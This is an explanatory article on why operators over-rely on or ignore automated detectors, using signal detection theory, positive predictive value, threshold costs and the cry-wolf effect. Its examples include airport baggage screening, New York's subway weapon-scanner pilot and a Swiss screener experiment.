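# Misuse and Disuse of Automated Detection Systems: Why Operators Rely on Alarms Too Much or Too Little

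## What misuse and disuse are, and how to describe a detector's errors

Automated detectors mark suspicious bags at airport checkpoints, faces in camera footage, sounds that may be gunshots, and traffic that may be an attack on a computer network. In many of these settings, the detector raises an alarm or stays silent, and a person, the operator, decides what to do. The two together are meant to do better than either would alone, but often they do not. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two ways operators use detectors poorly. Misuse is accepting the detector's output when checking or ignoring it would give better results. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a detector when using it would give better results.

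A screener is looking at an X-ray image of a cabin bag, in which an explosives detector has drawn a frame around a dense block beside a laptop. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports that screeners have only seconds for such a decision. A bag that looks suspect goes to a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand. If the block is cheese, and two seconds' attention would have shown that, a screener who sends the bag to secondary search simply because there is a frame wastes a colleague's time. In another case, the block is an explosive, but the screener has already seen forty frames that morning, all of them around food or toiletries. The screener clears the bag with barely a glance, and the explosive reaches the gate.

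### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms use, misuse and disuse come from *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on people and automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system properly or can bias their decisions. One such bias is automation bias, the habit of following the machine's cue instead of searching for oneself. Disuse is neglect or under-use of automation, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as its common cause.

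Their fourth term, abuse, is when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for how it will affect human performance. Nobody designs the operator's job, which consists of whatever tasks the machine leaves over. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse of this kind can promote both misuse and disuse. For example, an airport might buy an explosives detector and therefore halve the time a screener has for each image. The screener would no longer have time to check what lies inside each frame, and so would accept the frames unchecked. An observer would record this as misuse, although the manager who set the timetable caused it.

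Disuse can also start before operators ever use the detector. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are often so frequent because whoever traded them off against misses did not consider the base rate, the share of all cases that contain a target. For example, a supplier whose greatest fear is a missed bomb will make the detector respond to the faintest sign of one. Since hardly any bags contain bombs, almost every alarm is then false, and screeners learn to ignore the alarms. Retraining the screeners would not change the detector setting that causes the false alarms.

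### Four outcomes and two rates

Whether an operator should follow a detector depends on how often the detector errs and in which direction. There are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for a test of 1,000 bags, 100 of which contain a target (the thing the detector is meant to find).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag contains a target | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
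| Bag is harmless | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections | 900 |

The hit rate is the share of targets that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, 90 out of 900, or 0.10. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, 80 out of 170, and it changes with the base rate. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the hit and false-alarm rates. This detector gets 89% of the bags right, but a detector that never raised an alarm would get 90% right while missing every target.

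Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, assumes that every case yields some amount of evidence that a target is present. Bags with targets yield more evidence on average, but some harmless bags yield more than some bags with targets. The detector therefore needs a threshold, the amount of evidence at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because the detector catches more targets but also stops more harmless bags. Suppose that the detector in the table, at a lower threshold, has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. It now finds ten more targets and raises ninety more false alarms, but it is no better at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

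The measure of that ability is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, 0.80 gives 0.84, and 0.10 gives −1.28. At the first threshold, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and at the second it is 1.28 + 0.84, also 2.12. When the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, d′ is zero and the alarms carry no information. The formula applies to people as well, since a screener who examines images unaided has a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a threshold.

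For people who inspect X-ray images, however, d′ has a known defect. It assumes that the evidence varies as much among harmless bags as among bags with targets. Prohibited items differ a good deal in how hard they are to see, which probably spreads the second group more widely. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 certified screeners from an international airport judge 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item, and instructed them to decide sometimes as they normally would and sometimes more liberally, calling more bags suspect. Their d′ fell under the liberal instruction, though nothing had happened to their eyesight or their knowledge. A related measure stayed constant:

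d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here, s is the standard deviation of the evidence for harmless bags divided by that for bags with targets. The first experiment used an s of 0.6. In the second, 124 security officers rated their confidence in each decision, which gave an estimate of 0.5. The researchers recommend always reporting d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d′.

The correction is large enough to matter. A screener with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 has a d′ of 2.12. If s is 0.5 and the screener becomes more suspicious, stopping 20% of harmless bags, the hit rate rises only to about 0.86 and d′ drops to 1.90. A buyer who saw that drop after installing a detector might conclude that the alarms had confused the screeners, when the alarms had only made them more suspicious.

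### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished compliance, an operator's response to an alarm, from reliance, the response to the absence of one. For airport screeners, Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, describes compliance as the degree to which operators act in accordance with the alarm. Reliance is acting in accordance with the absence of an alarm, which at a checkpoint means letting an unmarked bag through. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of "rely", which covers any dependence on a machine.

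Too much compliance leads to commission errors, in which the operator acts on a false alarm. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a target because the detector was silent. A screener can be prone to one kind of error and not the other. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes compliance and reliance as somewhat independent responses, affected by different factors. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016), a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, identifies two such factors. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, and in the extreme people disregard true alarms as well, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Frequent misses reduce reliance, because operators who have seen the detector miss things go back to watching for themselves.

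One detector can therefore produce both misuse and disuse in the same person. A detector with a very low threshold raises many false alarms and misses little, so its screeners may come to doubt every frame while taking the absence of a frame as proof that a bag is clean. That second belief is also dangerous because the detector may cover only some threats. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* recounts that automated detection for cabin baggage began with explosives, and that algorithms for guns and knives came later. If a checkpoint has only the explosives detector, an image without a frame is no evidence about whether the bag contains a knife.

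The two responses can also be measured separately. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, calculated each person's threshold with the standard formula c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A higher c means the person is more reluctant to report a target. They calculated c for work without the detector, for cases with an alarm and for cases without one. Compliance is how much c falls when there is an alarm, and reliance is how much it rises when there is none.

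Suppose a screener working alone has the rates in the table, 0.80 and 0.10, so c is 0.22. On bags with a frame, the rates rise to 0.90 and 0.20 and c falls to −0.22, so compliance is 0.44. If c is still 0.22 on bags without a frame, reliance is zero, and the screener searches those bags as they would without the detector. We can't tell from these numbers whether that is a fault.

### When ignoring a detector is disuse

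Screeners who ignore alarms are not necessarily making a mistake. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, says a rational decision maker will follow an aid (the usual word for a detector in the experiments) when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Failing to follow it then is disuse, and following it when ignoring it would bring a better result is misuse. Identifying either fault therefore requires knowing both what the operator did and what would have happened otherwise.

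Suppose a screener working alone on the 1,000 test bags finds 70 of the 100 targets and stops 45 of the 900 harmless bags. The screener's d′ is then 2.17, practically the same as the detector's 2.12, so sensitivity doesn't determine whether the screener should follow the detector. Following it on every bag would find ten more targets but also lead to 45 more needless searches. If missing one target is worse than making four and a half needless searches, a screener who ignores this detector is disusing it. Missing a bomb is obviously worse, but missing a forgotten bottle of water might not be, and ignoring the detector would then be sensible.

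The calculation also depends on the base rate. If only one bag in a thousand contained a target, each additional find would come with about 500 needless searches. The judgement of the screener's behaviour might therefore change even if the screener, the detector and the behaviour all stayed the same.

These figures leave out a third option, which is to treat the alarm as one piece of evidence among others. People often try to do this, but not very well. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a simulated quality-control task in which they had to reject faulty products by judging the length of bars. The students' own d′ averaged 1.79. Half of them then worked with an aid better than themselves, with a d′ of 2.6, and half with a worse one, with a d′ of 1.05. In the first group, students who received no feedback on their decisions reached a joint d′ of 2.0, which was not significantly better than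 working alone and well below the aid's own 2.6. Feedback after every decision raised the joint d′ to 2.48. In the second group, the joint d′ was about 1.6 with or without feedback, significantly worse than working alone. Both groups followed the aid to some extent, but the first group relied on it too little and the second too much.

A detector that is weaker than the operator overall can still be worth having if it catches what the operator tends to miss. Wiczorek and Meyer advise pairing people with aids only where their abilities complement each other. Their result shows that participants did worse with the weak aid, given how much they relied on it, but it doesn't rule out that such an aid could help if used differently. The conditions were also very different from those at a checkpoint, since the participants were students and half of the products were faulty.

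Some evidence suggests that ignoring a detector can help. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites a driving-simulator experiment on collision warnings that found a benefit from false alarms, because people who had started ignoring the unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard. It would be odd to call their low compliance disuse in that case.

Dzindolet and colleagues skipped the comparison and counted errors. In their experiment, participants looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was there. An aid gave its answer first. The researchers measured misuse as the probability that the participant erred when the aid was wrong (0.27) and disuse as the probability that the participant erred when the aid was right (0.13). They concluded that people were more likely to err by relying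 on the aid than by ignoring it.

This measure is convenient, but it does not fit the definition of misuse by gains and losses. Someone who follows an excellent aid on every slide will be wrong every time the aid is wrong, and so will get the maximum score for misuse, even if no other policy would have produced fewer errors. Some of the slides the aid got wrong may also have been hard for anybody. To tell misuse from bad luck, we need to know how the same people do on the same slides without the aid.

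### Trust

Operators must make this comparison themselves, usually without knowing their own hit rate or the detector's. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) notes that both faults can arise when people don't recognise that they have a choice, or when they misjudge the value of the automated or manual option. Researchers often use the term "trust" when they study such misjudgements.

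Lee and See give the most useful account of misuse and disuse in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust should match what the system can do, and they call the closeness of that match calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which may lead to disuse. In one of their cases, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At the other extreme, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

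Calibration alone is too coarse for a screening detector, and Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large improvement in the detector barely changes the operator's trust in it. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If a detector is excellent on explosives and poor on knives, a screener who trusts it equally for both may judge it fairly on average but will trust it too little on explosives and too much on knives.

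Trust is an attitude, whereas compliance and reliance are behaviour, and trust does not always lead to either. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions only as far as circumstances permit. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to engage it, or may find that doing so is not worth the effort. Drnec and colleagues report that some people say they trust a system but choose to work manually, while others say they do not trust it but follow it anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, trust after training correlated modestly with later reliance (r = 0.31) but not with compliance. Screeners' questionnaire answers about their trust in a new detector are therefore weak evidence of how they will respond to its next alarm.

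## Working out what an alarm is worth and setting the threshold

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm is the chance that it is true, and the easiest way to find it is to count true and false alarms. Suppose an airport tests a detector on 1,000 bags, 120 of which contain a target. The detector has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, so it raises 96 true alarms (80% of 120) and 88 false ones (10% of 880). The PPV is 52%, because 96 of the 184 alarms are true.

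The airport then installs the detector at a checkpoint where one bag in 10,000 contains a target. A million bags now include 100 targets, and 80 of those raise an alarm. The other 999,900 bags raise 99,990 false alarms. The PPV has fallen to 0.08%, or about one true alarm in every 1,250, although the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate have not changed.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, and Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, set it out for alarms of this kind. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate:

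PPV = (H × p) / [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

The top line is the share of all bags that contain a target and raise an alarm. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless and raise one anyway. The same relation is simpler in odds:

odds that an alarm is true = (H / F) × p / (1 − p)

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds by eight, whatever the base rate. In the trial, the odds before an alarm are 12 to 88, so an alarm makes them slightly better than even. At the checkpoint they start at 1 to 9,999, and an alarm raises them only to 8 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 in 1,250.

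When targets are rare, PPV is roughly p × H / F, so large improvements have to come from lowering the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate from 0.80 to 1 would increase the PPV by only a quarter, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would double it. For half the alarms at this checkpoint to be true, the detector would have to stop no more than 8 harmless bags in 100,000 while still catching 80% of targets, which requires a d′ of about 4.6. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, found that commonly used diagnostic tests have a d′ between 1 and 2, and that values of 3 or more are rare.

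An alarm with a low PPV can still be worth acting on. Botzer and colleagues compare the expected value of acting on an alarm with that of dismissing it. For an operator who has only the alarm to go on, acting is better when the odds that the alarm is true exceed the loss from a needless search divided by the loss from a missed target. If one alarm in 1,250 is true, a search is worthwhile when missing a target is worse than about 1,250 needless searches.

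### Why a detector can pass its trials and still be almost always wrong

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that warnings of danger often have a low positive predictive value (PPV), even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict, because the dangerous condition is rare. They added that operators therefore respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about collision alarms in cars. Engineers had by then built alarms with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates, but drivers come close to a collision so rarely that only a small proportion of the alarms would be true.

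The most extreme figure comes from luggage screening. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. A 1989 estimate was that in ordinary service it would produce 5 million false alarms for each true one, which implies a base rate of about one bag in 95 million.

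Trials overstate an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that it is right, because they include a far higher proportion of targets than a real checkpoint would meet. Testers add targets because, at one target in 10,000 bags, an airport would have to screen a million bags to see how the detector handles 100 targets. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint in which 30% of the images contained a forbidden item, such as a knife or gun. The best aid raised 27 true alarms and 7 false ones per 100 images, a PPV of 79%. With the same hit and false-alarm rates but one target in 10,000 images, its PPV would be 0.09%. Participants in such an experiment learn that an alarm is usually right, which screeners at a real checkpoint could not learn from experience.

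Cazares (2015) wrote *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, for the officials who buy threat detection systems for the US defence and homeland security departments. In her account, developers look at the hit rate and the false-alarm rate because they want to know how many of the threats the system catches. Operators care about the PPV and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged items that are not threats. In her hypothetical example, a cargo scanner has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Out of 10,100 items, 100 of them threats, it raises 90 true alarms and 500 false ones. A developer would consider this scanner excellent, even though 85% of the alarms its operator receives are false.

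Cazares also offers an inexpensive way around the testing problem. Testers can run the trial with threats in half the items, measure the hit and false-alarm rates, and then calculate the PPV and NPV for the base rate expected in service. Her scanner would have a PPV of 95% in such a trial, and a buyer who expected the same figure in service would be badly misled. The method works only if the harmless items in the trial resemble those in service. Testers also need a separate estimate of the base rate, for which Cazares suggests using historical data or intelligence.

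She is less convincing when she concludes from the scanner's NPV, which is close to 1, that the operator can rest assured when there is no alarm. Because 99% of the items were harmless, a scanner that never raised an alarm would have an NPV of 0.99. A fairer measure is how much the absence of an alarm lowers the risk. For this scanner, the risk falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 950, and for the airport detector it falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 45,000.

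The usual false-alarm rate cannot be calculated for some detectors. A microphone that detects gunshots, or a vehicle that scans a road for buried bombs, receives a continuous stream of data, so there is no sensible way to count how often it correctly stayed silent. Cazares recommends counting false alarms per hour, per kilometre or per unit of area instead. The PPV can still be calculated, since it needs only the numbers of true and false alarms.

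### Where to put the threshold

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. The table shows its effect on the airport detector over a million bags, 100 of which contain a target. The detector's d′ is 2.12 at every threshold. The calculation uses the standard model, which assumes that the evidence varies as much among targets as among harmless bags.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Targets missed | False alarms | PPV |
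|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 10 | 199,980 | 0.04% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 20 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 0.42 | 0.01 | 58 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 0.17 | 0.001 | 83 | 1,000 | 1.7% |

No setting of this detector gives both credible alarms and a useful hit rate. Each step down the table produces thousands fewer false alarms but misses more targets. Even in the last row, where the detector misses 83 of 100 targets, more than 98% of its alarms are false.

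The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Consider a bag that yields a certain amount of evidence, and call the likelihood ratio the number of times more common that evidence is among bags with targets than among harmless ones. Multiplying it by p / (1 − p) gives the odds that this bag contains a target. An alarm is worth raising if those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The detector should therefore raise an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio is above

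[(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this rule to 1954 work on signal detection. In their full version, each cost also includes the lost benefit of the correct decision. The threshold should be stricter when targets are rare and more lenient when misses have serious consequences.

At the setting in the second row of the table, the least suspicious bags that still raise an alarm have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. During the trial, with targets in 12% of bags, that setting would be right if one miss were as bad as 4.6 needless searches. At the checkpoint, it is right only if one miss is as bad as about 6,300 needless searches. An airport that keeps the trial setting in service is therefore treating a miss as more than a thousand times worse than it did in the trial, probably without anyone noticing.

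The rule can also justify settings that look absurd. The explosives detector with 5 million false alarms per true one had a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 5% each, which under the standard model puts its threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1. With one bomb in 95 million bags, that threshold is best if a missed bomb costs 95 million times as much as a needless search. If a search costs $10, the missed bomb would have to cost $950 million, which is plausible for an airliner and its passengers. A low PPV alone therefore doesn't show that a threshold is badly set.

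Someone has to decide how serious each kind of error is. Scurich and colleagues call the trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment" and argue that security officials already make it implicitly. Officials can avoid stating that judgement by fixing one error rate, but they still make it, because fixing one rate determines the other. Scurich and colleagues give the example of a score that picks out low-risk passengers for quicker screening. If the score has a d′ of 1 and officials allow only 1% of the other passengers into the quick lane, about 90% of the low-risk passengers will be kept out of it too.

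### The fail-safe habit

In practice, designers seldom start from the costs. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), observe that designers usually take a fail-safe approach and set the threshold low to minimize misses, which makes most aids prone to false alarms. Buyers encourage this. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and manufacturers were willing to comply. Any detector can meet such a specification if its threshold is low enough, since one that raised an alarm every time would have a hit rate of 1.

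Those false alarms burden other people. One aircraft circling the field because of a wind-shear warning can strain air-traffic control at a busy airport for several hours. Swets and colleagues report that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the devices distracted pilots and controllers so much.

Operators may not find the best threshold when they set it themselves. Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to run a simulated production line on which a red or green signal was the only sign of whether a product was faulty. The students knew the costs and the share of faulty products, set the signal's threshold themselves and could change it after every ten products. None of the groups found the best setting. The group shown the PPV and NPV for each setting came closest, closer than a group shown the hit and false-alarm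 rates. If operators help set the threshold, the display should therefore show them what share of alarms will be true.

### What the rule leaves out

The cost rule assumes that every alarm leads to a search, but officers sometimes ignore alarms. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee. According to *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018), they set off an alarm, which counted as a hit for the detector, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the uranium store heard hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance work.

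If operators ignore more alarms when more of them are false, a stricter threshold can catch more targets. Suppose screeners act on only half the alarms in the second row of the table, chosen at random, but would act on every alarm in the third. They would then find 40 targets and make about 50,000 needless searches at the lenient setting, compared with 42 targets and 10,000 needless searches at the strict one.

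Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked this out for weather warnings. If protection costs C and an unprotected storm costs L, the standard advice is to warn whenever the probability of a storm exceeds C / L. With protection at 1% of the loss, that means warning at a probability of 1%. Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who comply depend on the threshold:

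compliance = (warning threshold)^λ

The larger λ is, the less people tolerate false alarms. When λ is zero, everybody complies whatever the threshold, and C / L remains the best threshold. With λ at 0.2, a threshold of 1% would reduce compliance to about 40%. The best threshold in that case was about 30%, and raising it to that level cut the expected cost by more than half, provided confident forecasts were fairly common.

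That proviso matters a lot for security screening. The gain was greatest for fairly frequent events and users moderately intolerant of false alarms. It was less than 5% where confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, because those users responded only to near-certain warnings, which they seldom received. A checkpoint resembles the second case more than the first. Moving from the second row of the table to the third raises the share of true alarms from one in 1,250 to one in 240, but a screener who sees only false alarms all week may not notice the difference. The airport would then miss 38 more targets per million bags for very little benefit. The compliance formula is also an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say the real relationship is poorly understood. A buyer would need measurements of how operators' compliance changes with false alarms before using the formula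 to choose a setting. A second, more accurate check on each alarm may be a better way to raise the PPV.

Attackers can also respond to a threshold. Scurich and colleagues learned that the US Transportation Security Administration selects passengers for quicker screening partly at random, so that an adversary can't count on any particular profile getting through. A better score raises a passenger's chance of selection, but there is no fixed cut-off.

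### New York's subway weapon scanners

In the summer of 2024, New York City tested portable weapon scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations. The police department's four-sentence statement on the results reported 2,749 scans over 30 days, with 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

The PPV depends on what counts as a target. If all 12 knives count, and each set off its own alarm, there were 130 alarms and the PPV was 9%. But the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry. CBS News' *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say* quotes a Legal Aid Society lawyer who inferred from the lack of arrests that they were legal. If they were, and only illegal weapons count, the PPV was zero. It was also zero for guns, which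 Mayor Eric Adams had emphasised when he launched the scheme.

The police put false positives at 4.29%, which is 118 of all 2,749 scans. A critic writing for Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, put the "false positive rate" at 90%, which is 118 of the 130 alarms. Both calculations are correct. The first is the developer's measure and the second is the operator's, so it is worth checking which one a seller means in a sales brochure. Roulston and Smith, for instance, use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that prove false.

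The lack of guns found and the lack of shootings are both weak evidence of whether the pilot worked. The Legal Aid Society called it "objectively a failure", partly because it found no guns. But if one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would find none in about three out of four pilots of this size. The police pointed out that there had been no shootings at the stations with scanners, and City Hall said the scanners had deterred criminals. But violent crime is rare in the subway, and 20 stations could easily go a month without a shooting anyway.

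The false alarms are better evidence because there were enough to estimate a rate. At the same rate, a million scanned riders would produce about 43,000 false alarms, and millions of people enter the system every day. If one in 10,000 riders carried a gun and the scanners caught 90% of those guns, officers would stop nearly 500 people for each gun they found. The 90% is a guess, since the published results don't include the number of weapons the scanners missed. To measure the hit rate, the police would have had to send people through carrying weapons.

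## Predicting when false alarms will make operators stop responding

If the scanners in New York's subway stopped nearly 500 riders for each gun, the officers searching those riders would soon expect every alarm to be false. Anyone installing such a detector needs to know in advance whether the officers will keep searching properly. In the cry-wolf effect, operators come to neglect even true alarms. They find that many alarms are false, lower their estimate of the positive predictive value (PPV), and then respond more slowly or less often.

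How far the estimate falls depends partly on what operators believed at the start and how firmly they believed it. Suppose a screener expects half of a new detector's alarms to be true, as firmly as if they had already seen five true alarms and five false ones. After forty false alarms in a row, the screener's estimate drops to 10%, as if they had seen 5 true alarms out of 50. A colleague who also expected half to be true, but as firmly as if they had already seen 100 alarms, would still estimate 36%.

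The estimate can also become outdated. Screeners learn whether an alarm was true only if someone searches the bag, so those who clear most marked bags without a search get little new evidence. If a software update then halves the false alarms, they may not notice.

Operators often slow down before they stop responding. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. Some pilots had a perfect alarm, some had one that mostly erred by giving false alarms, some had one that mostly erred by missing failures, and some had no alarm. While inspecting a target, pilots with the perfect alarm first looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after it sounded. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms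 took 16 seconds, hardly better than the 19 seconds that pilots without an alarm took to look after a failure began. The false-alarm group then checked the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group before responding. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, and the false-alarm group caught 42% of them, compared with 92% for pilots without an alarm.

When the pilots were less busy, every group caught every failure. A trial run when operators aren't busy could therefore miss the cry-wolf effect. Pilots reacted strongly to the false-alarm-prone detector even though it produced only three false alarms in the whole experiment. The experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect, and this may have influenced them more than the false alarms did.

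### Why matching the response rate to the PPV is a poor rule

People often respond to alarms at roughly the rate they believe the alarms are true, which is called probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described it in a 1995 paper on alarms of varying reliability. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises later experiments in which people learned that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and complied at corresponding rates.

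Matching is never the best policy for an operator whose only information is the alarm. Suppose 25 out of 100 alarms are true. The table compares the losses from three policies, using one needless search as the unit.

| Policy | True alarms ignored | Needless searches | Total cost if a miss is as bad as 1 search | Total cost if a miss is as bad as 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
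| Respond to 25% at random | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 206 |
| Respond to none | 25 | 0 | 25 | 250 |

If a miss is no worse than a needless search, the operator should ignore every alarm, and if it is ten times worse, the operator should respond to every alarm. Matching comes second both times. With r for the share of alarms that get a response, the average cost per alarm is

r × (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless search + (1 − r) × PPV × cost of a miss

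This is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end, r = 0 or r = 1. If the two policies do equally well, the line is flat and any r will do. In other words, if the alarms all look alike and one is worth a search, they all are.

The loss is largest when targets are rare. At the airport checkpoint, only one alarm in 1,250 was true. Screeners who matched their search rate to that proportion would search one marked bag in 1,250 and find about one of the 1,600 targets in 16 million bags.

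Not all operators match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. According to *A Controlled Experiment*, operators who can't verify an alarm tend to comply with all alarms or ignore all of them, which saves effort. This works better than matching, provided they choose the right one of the two.

Operators who can check alarms may be able to tell true ones from false ones. A screener who did this perfectly would accept every true alarm and no false ones, so the acceptance rate would equal the PPV. But the rate would also equal the PPV if a screener couldn't tell the alarms apart and accepted that proportion of them. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring compliance with true and false alarms separately.

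### Airport screeners who dismissed true alarms

The best evidence from professionals comes from an experiment by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), described in detail in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA. In the experiment, 122 airport screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives in simulated X-ray images of cabin bags. An explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas, and the screeners could dismiss its alarms. The first of the detector's three versions resembled equipment then in use, the second had a stricter threshold, and the third was the first version switched on for only a quarter of the bags, as an airport might do if it screened by passenger risk. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

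| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active on a quarter of bags | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

This design separates the effects of sensitivity and PPV, which usually change together. The standard and stricter detectors have the same sensitivity but different PPVs, while the standard and part-time detectors have the same PPV but very different sensitivities. Compliance rose and fell with PPV. The share of threats that screeners found depended more on sensitivity, and was higher with the standard and stricter detectors than with the part-time one.

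Ranking the detectors by overall accuracy would have put them in the wrong order. The PPVs imply that roughly 9% of the images contained explosives. At that base rate, the standard detector is correct about 81% of the time and the part-time detector about 88%.

The cry-wolf effect was strongest for bare explosives, which lack the wires, detonator and power source of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless organic mass. Screeners with the standard detector ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. An earlier study, with detectors that used a single view of each bag, found much the same. Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs with every detector, even the one that marked only 21% of them. They also complied more often with alarms on complete bombs, but CASRA reasonably infers that this was because they could see those bombs for themselves.

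The screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random, although compliance of 28% with a PPV of 0.3 looks like probability matching. Their own false-alarm rate was similar in all three conditions and only slightly higher than without a detector, even though the standard detector gave four times as many false alarms as the others. They were evidently checking the images and clearing most of the harmless bags correctly, but this check worked poorly on bare explosives, where they most needed the detector's help.

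Whether it was reasonable to dismiss an alarm therefore depends on what the image could reveal. Suppose that 30% of alarms are true and that the only threat is a complete bomb. The screener sees no wires or detonator, which is ten times as common in images of harmless bags as in images of bags with bombs. The chance of a bomb falls to about 4%, and dismissing the alarm may be sensible if searches are burdensome enough. If the threat is a bare explosive, the lack of wires is not evidence against it, and the chance stays at 30%. Dismissing that alarm would make sense only if missing an explosive were less bad than two and a third needless searches, when in fact it is far worse.

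At a real checkpoint, the PPV would be much lower than in the experiment. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of images contain real or simulated explosives, almost all of them planted by inspectors or inserted by threat image projection, which adds recorded images of prohibited items to live screening. At that base rate, the PPV would be 4% to 8% for the standard detector and 11% to 20% for the stricter one. If compliance keeps falling as the PPV falls, screeners would ignore a larger share of alarms than they did in the experiment, although Huegli and colleagues did not test values that low.

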